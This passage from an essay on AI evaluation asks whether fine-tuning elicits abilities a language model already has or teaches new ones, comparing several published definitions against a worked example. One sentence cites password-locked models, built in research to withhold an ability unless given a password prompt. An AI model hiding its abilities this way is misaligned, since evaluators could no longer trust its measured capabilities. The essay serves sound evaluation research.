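By their definition, that is a new capability. But a model with a 0.24% chance per attempt would have a 92% chance of solving the problem at least once in 1,024 attempts, so with that budget the same training would count as elicitation. The training data also contained no chains, so whatever the models learned about single steps, their ability to combine them probably came from earlier training. Format may have contributed too, because average rewards started near zero and only answers in a box counted.

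Wang and colleagues also compare a model's success rate on whole problems with the product of its success rates on the steps. This comparison is useful even if one disagrees with the thresholds. If the two figures match, more reliable steps can explain the gain. The two-operation model solves 0.1% of whole problems, although the product is 81%, so it either can't chain the operations or usually doesn't attempt to.

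### Few bits or many

Under definitions based on information, elicitation and teaching differ by degree. For Donoway and colleagues, elicitation takes few bits and teaching takes many. The two-operation model gives the right answer a probability of one in 1,000, so its first label provides about ten bits. If that label is enough to make the model chain the operations from then on, the gain is about as clear a case of elicitation as this definition allows. If the model needs thousands of labels to learn to carry the intermediate string from one operation to the next, the gain is closer to teaching.

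Task complexity doesn't help classify this example, because both operations, like the "-ka" rule, fit in one line of Python. It is more useful for chains that no short program can do, such as translating a French sentence and then summarising it. A short prompt telling the model to write out the translation first might produce most of the gain, and a megabyte of new weights might produce the rest.

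### Would it succeed if it tried?

Philosophers often analyse the human ability "she can do it" as "she would do it if she tried". Harding and Sharadin build on this work and propose that a model has a capability if, under some background conditions, such as a prompt and sampling settings, it reliably succeeds when it tries.

An output counts as "trying" to do a task if aiming at the task is the best explanation of the output, and this doesn't require intentions. One way to test this is to check that the output changes when something relevant to the task changes, and stays the same when something irrelevant does. A model prompted to answer 57 to every question will get 23 + 34 right, but it isn't adding, because it will also answer 57 to 24 + 34.

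Harding and Sharadin would test a model under several sets of conditions, discard the outputs that aren't attempts at the task, and check whether it reliably succeeds on the rest. Suppose the two-operation model is asked to reverse "abc" and then repeat the first letter, and it usually answers "aabc", which leaves out the reversal. Swapping the order of the operations changes the right answer from "ccba" to "cbaa". If the model still answers "aabc", it isn't trying to chain them, so they would discard those outputs. If it nearly always succeeds on the rest, it had the ability but rarely used it, and fine-tuning elicited it. If its answers depend on the order but are garbled, it lacked the ability and fine-tuning taught it.

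This separates two cases that sampling treats alike, but the evidence may be thin because only about one output in 1,000 might count as a try. Harding and Sharadin warn against claims about tasks that a model tries on only a narrow range of questions, and suggest that evidence from inside the model may be more appropriate there. They also want evaluators to decide in advance what counts as trying, so that no one can excuse every failure as a lack of trying.

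They identify a model by its architecture and parameters, so changing the prompt only changes the conditions of the test, while fine-tuning produces a different model. The tuned model's success therefore doesn't directly show what the base model could do. Fine-tuning elicited an ability only if the base model would already have succeeded reliably under some prompt or sampling method. Password-locked models meet this standard because the password is such a prompt. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 genuine tries does not, so making it reliable counts as giving it the ability. Li and Liu could call the same change tail reweighting.

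Drawing the line between prompts and weights seems too strict, because a prompt and a tiny weight change may have exactly the same effect, yet only the weight change makes a new model. Harding and Sharadin regard where a model ends as largely a convention. The line also seems too loose, because their definition doesn't limit what a prompt may contain. A prompt with a complete grammar of a little-written language might let a model form the language's plurals reliably, and the model would then count as having had the ability all along. Limiting the information in the prompt, as task complexity does, would fix this.

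### Competence and performance

The linguist Noam Chomsky drew a similar distinction between competence and performance in 1965. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes competence as a speaker's idealised knowledge of a grammar, and performance as the constrained use of that knowledge in practice. Competence and good performance can each occur without the other. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) gives the examples of a student who does well by cheating and a student who knows the subject but panics and does badly.

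That paper finds that researchers who study language models mostly worry about the cheating student. BERT, for instance, did well at judging whether one sentence follows from another, partly by assuming that a sentence implies anything made up of its own words (*Representation in large language models*, 2025). Its performance fell on examples where this shortcut gives the wrong answer. When fine-tuning teaches such a shortcut, the score rises even though the model has neither learned nor revealed the ability the test is supposed to measure.

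Elicitation brings out competence that a model already has but doesn't show in its performance. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a base model that can't answer a test about false beliefs in the required format, but shows the relevant competence in the probabilities it assigns to alternative completions. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) suggests more generally that, if the distinction between competence and performance applies to language models at all, competence is the information in the probabilities they assign to text, and performance is how they respond to prompts.

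*Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (2024) applies the distinction to fine-tuning by comparing base models with their chat versions. It reports that instruction tuning improved performance on linguistic tasks without significantly altering competence. If the measure of competence is sound, this result is what we would expect from elicitation, although the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that competence stayed the same.

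Whether the two-operation model has the competence to chain depends on what counts as a limit on performance. The model gives "ccba" a probability of only 0.1%, so by the probability rule it lacks that competence. But if it succeeds when allowed to write down the reversed string first, it resembles a person who can multiply large numbers on paper but not in their head, and most people would say that person knows how to multiply. We usually treat humans' limited memory and attention as obstacles to using knowledge, but researchers have no agreed list of such obstacles for language models.

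### Stating the claim in full

A distinction can be relative and still be useful. Whether a town is within walking distance depends on the walker and the time available, but once someone states both, the claim is true or false. A claim about elicitation or teaching likewise needs to specify:

- the base model, including whether it has already had instruction tuning
- the task and what counts as a correct answer
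- the target score
- what the base model may use, such as prompts, repeated attempts, tools and a checker
- what fine-tuning supplied, such as worked solutions from a stronger model or rewards for the model's own attempts.

The purpose of the evaluation should determine the budget. A company that wants to know what ordinary customers can get from a chatbot might allow one attempt and any prompt a customer could write. An evaluator worried about misuse of published weights should allow thousands of attempts if a misuser could tell which answers were right. The target score also depends on the purpose. Harding and Sharadin note that for some harmful abilities, such as producing hate speech, a single success may be concerning.

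Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest that a relative measure could also help evaluators judge the risk of publishing a model's weights. They would ask how much the weights shorten the program needed for a dangerous task. If the difference is small, publication makes the task little easier. Evaluators can't yet measure this difference because the program's length without the model is unknown.

Two apparently opposite claims about the two-operation model can both be true once the details are specified. Fine-tuning elicited the ability to chain at 80% accuracy relative to 10,000 attempts and a checker, but taught it relative to one attempt and a plain request. Evaluators who still disagree after specifying these details disagree about a measurement, which they can repeat.

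Published results can be stated in the same form. Based on the experiments by Du and colleagues, one could say that reinforcement learning elicited correct answers to 29 GSM8K problems from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a pretrained-only model, relative to 64 attempts per problem. To say the same about valid reasoning, one would first have to check the base model's solutions.
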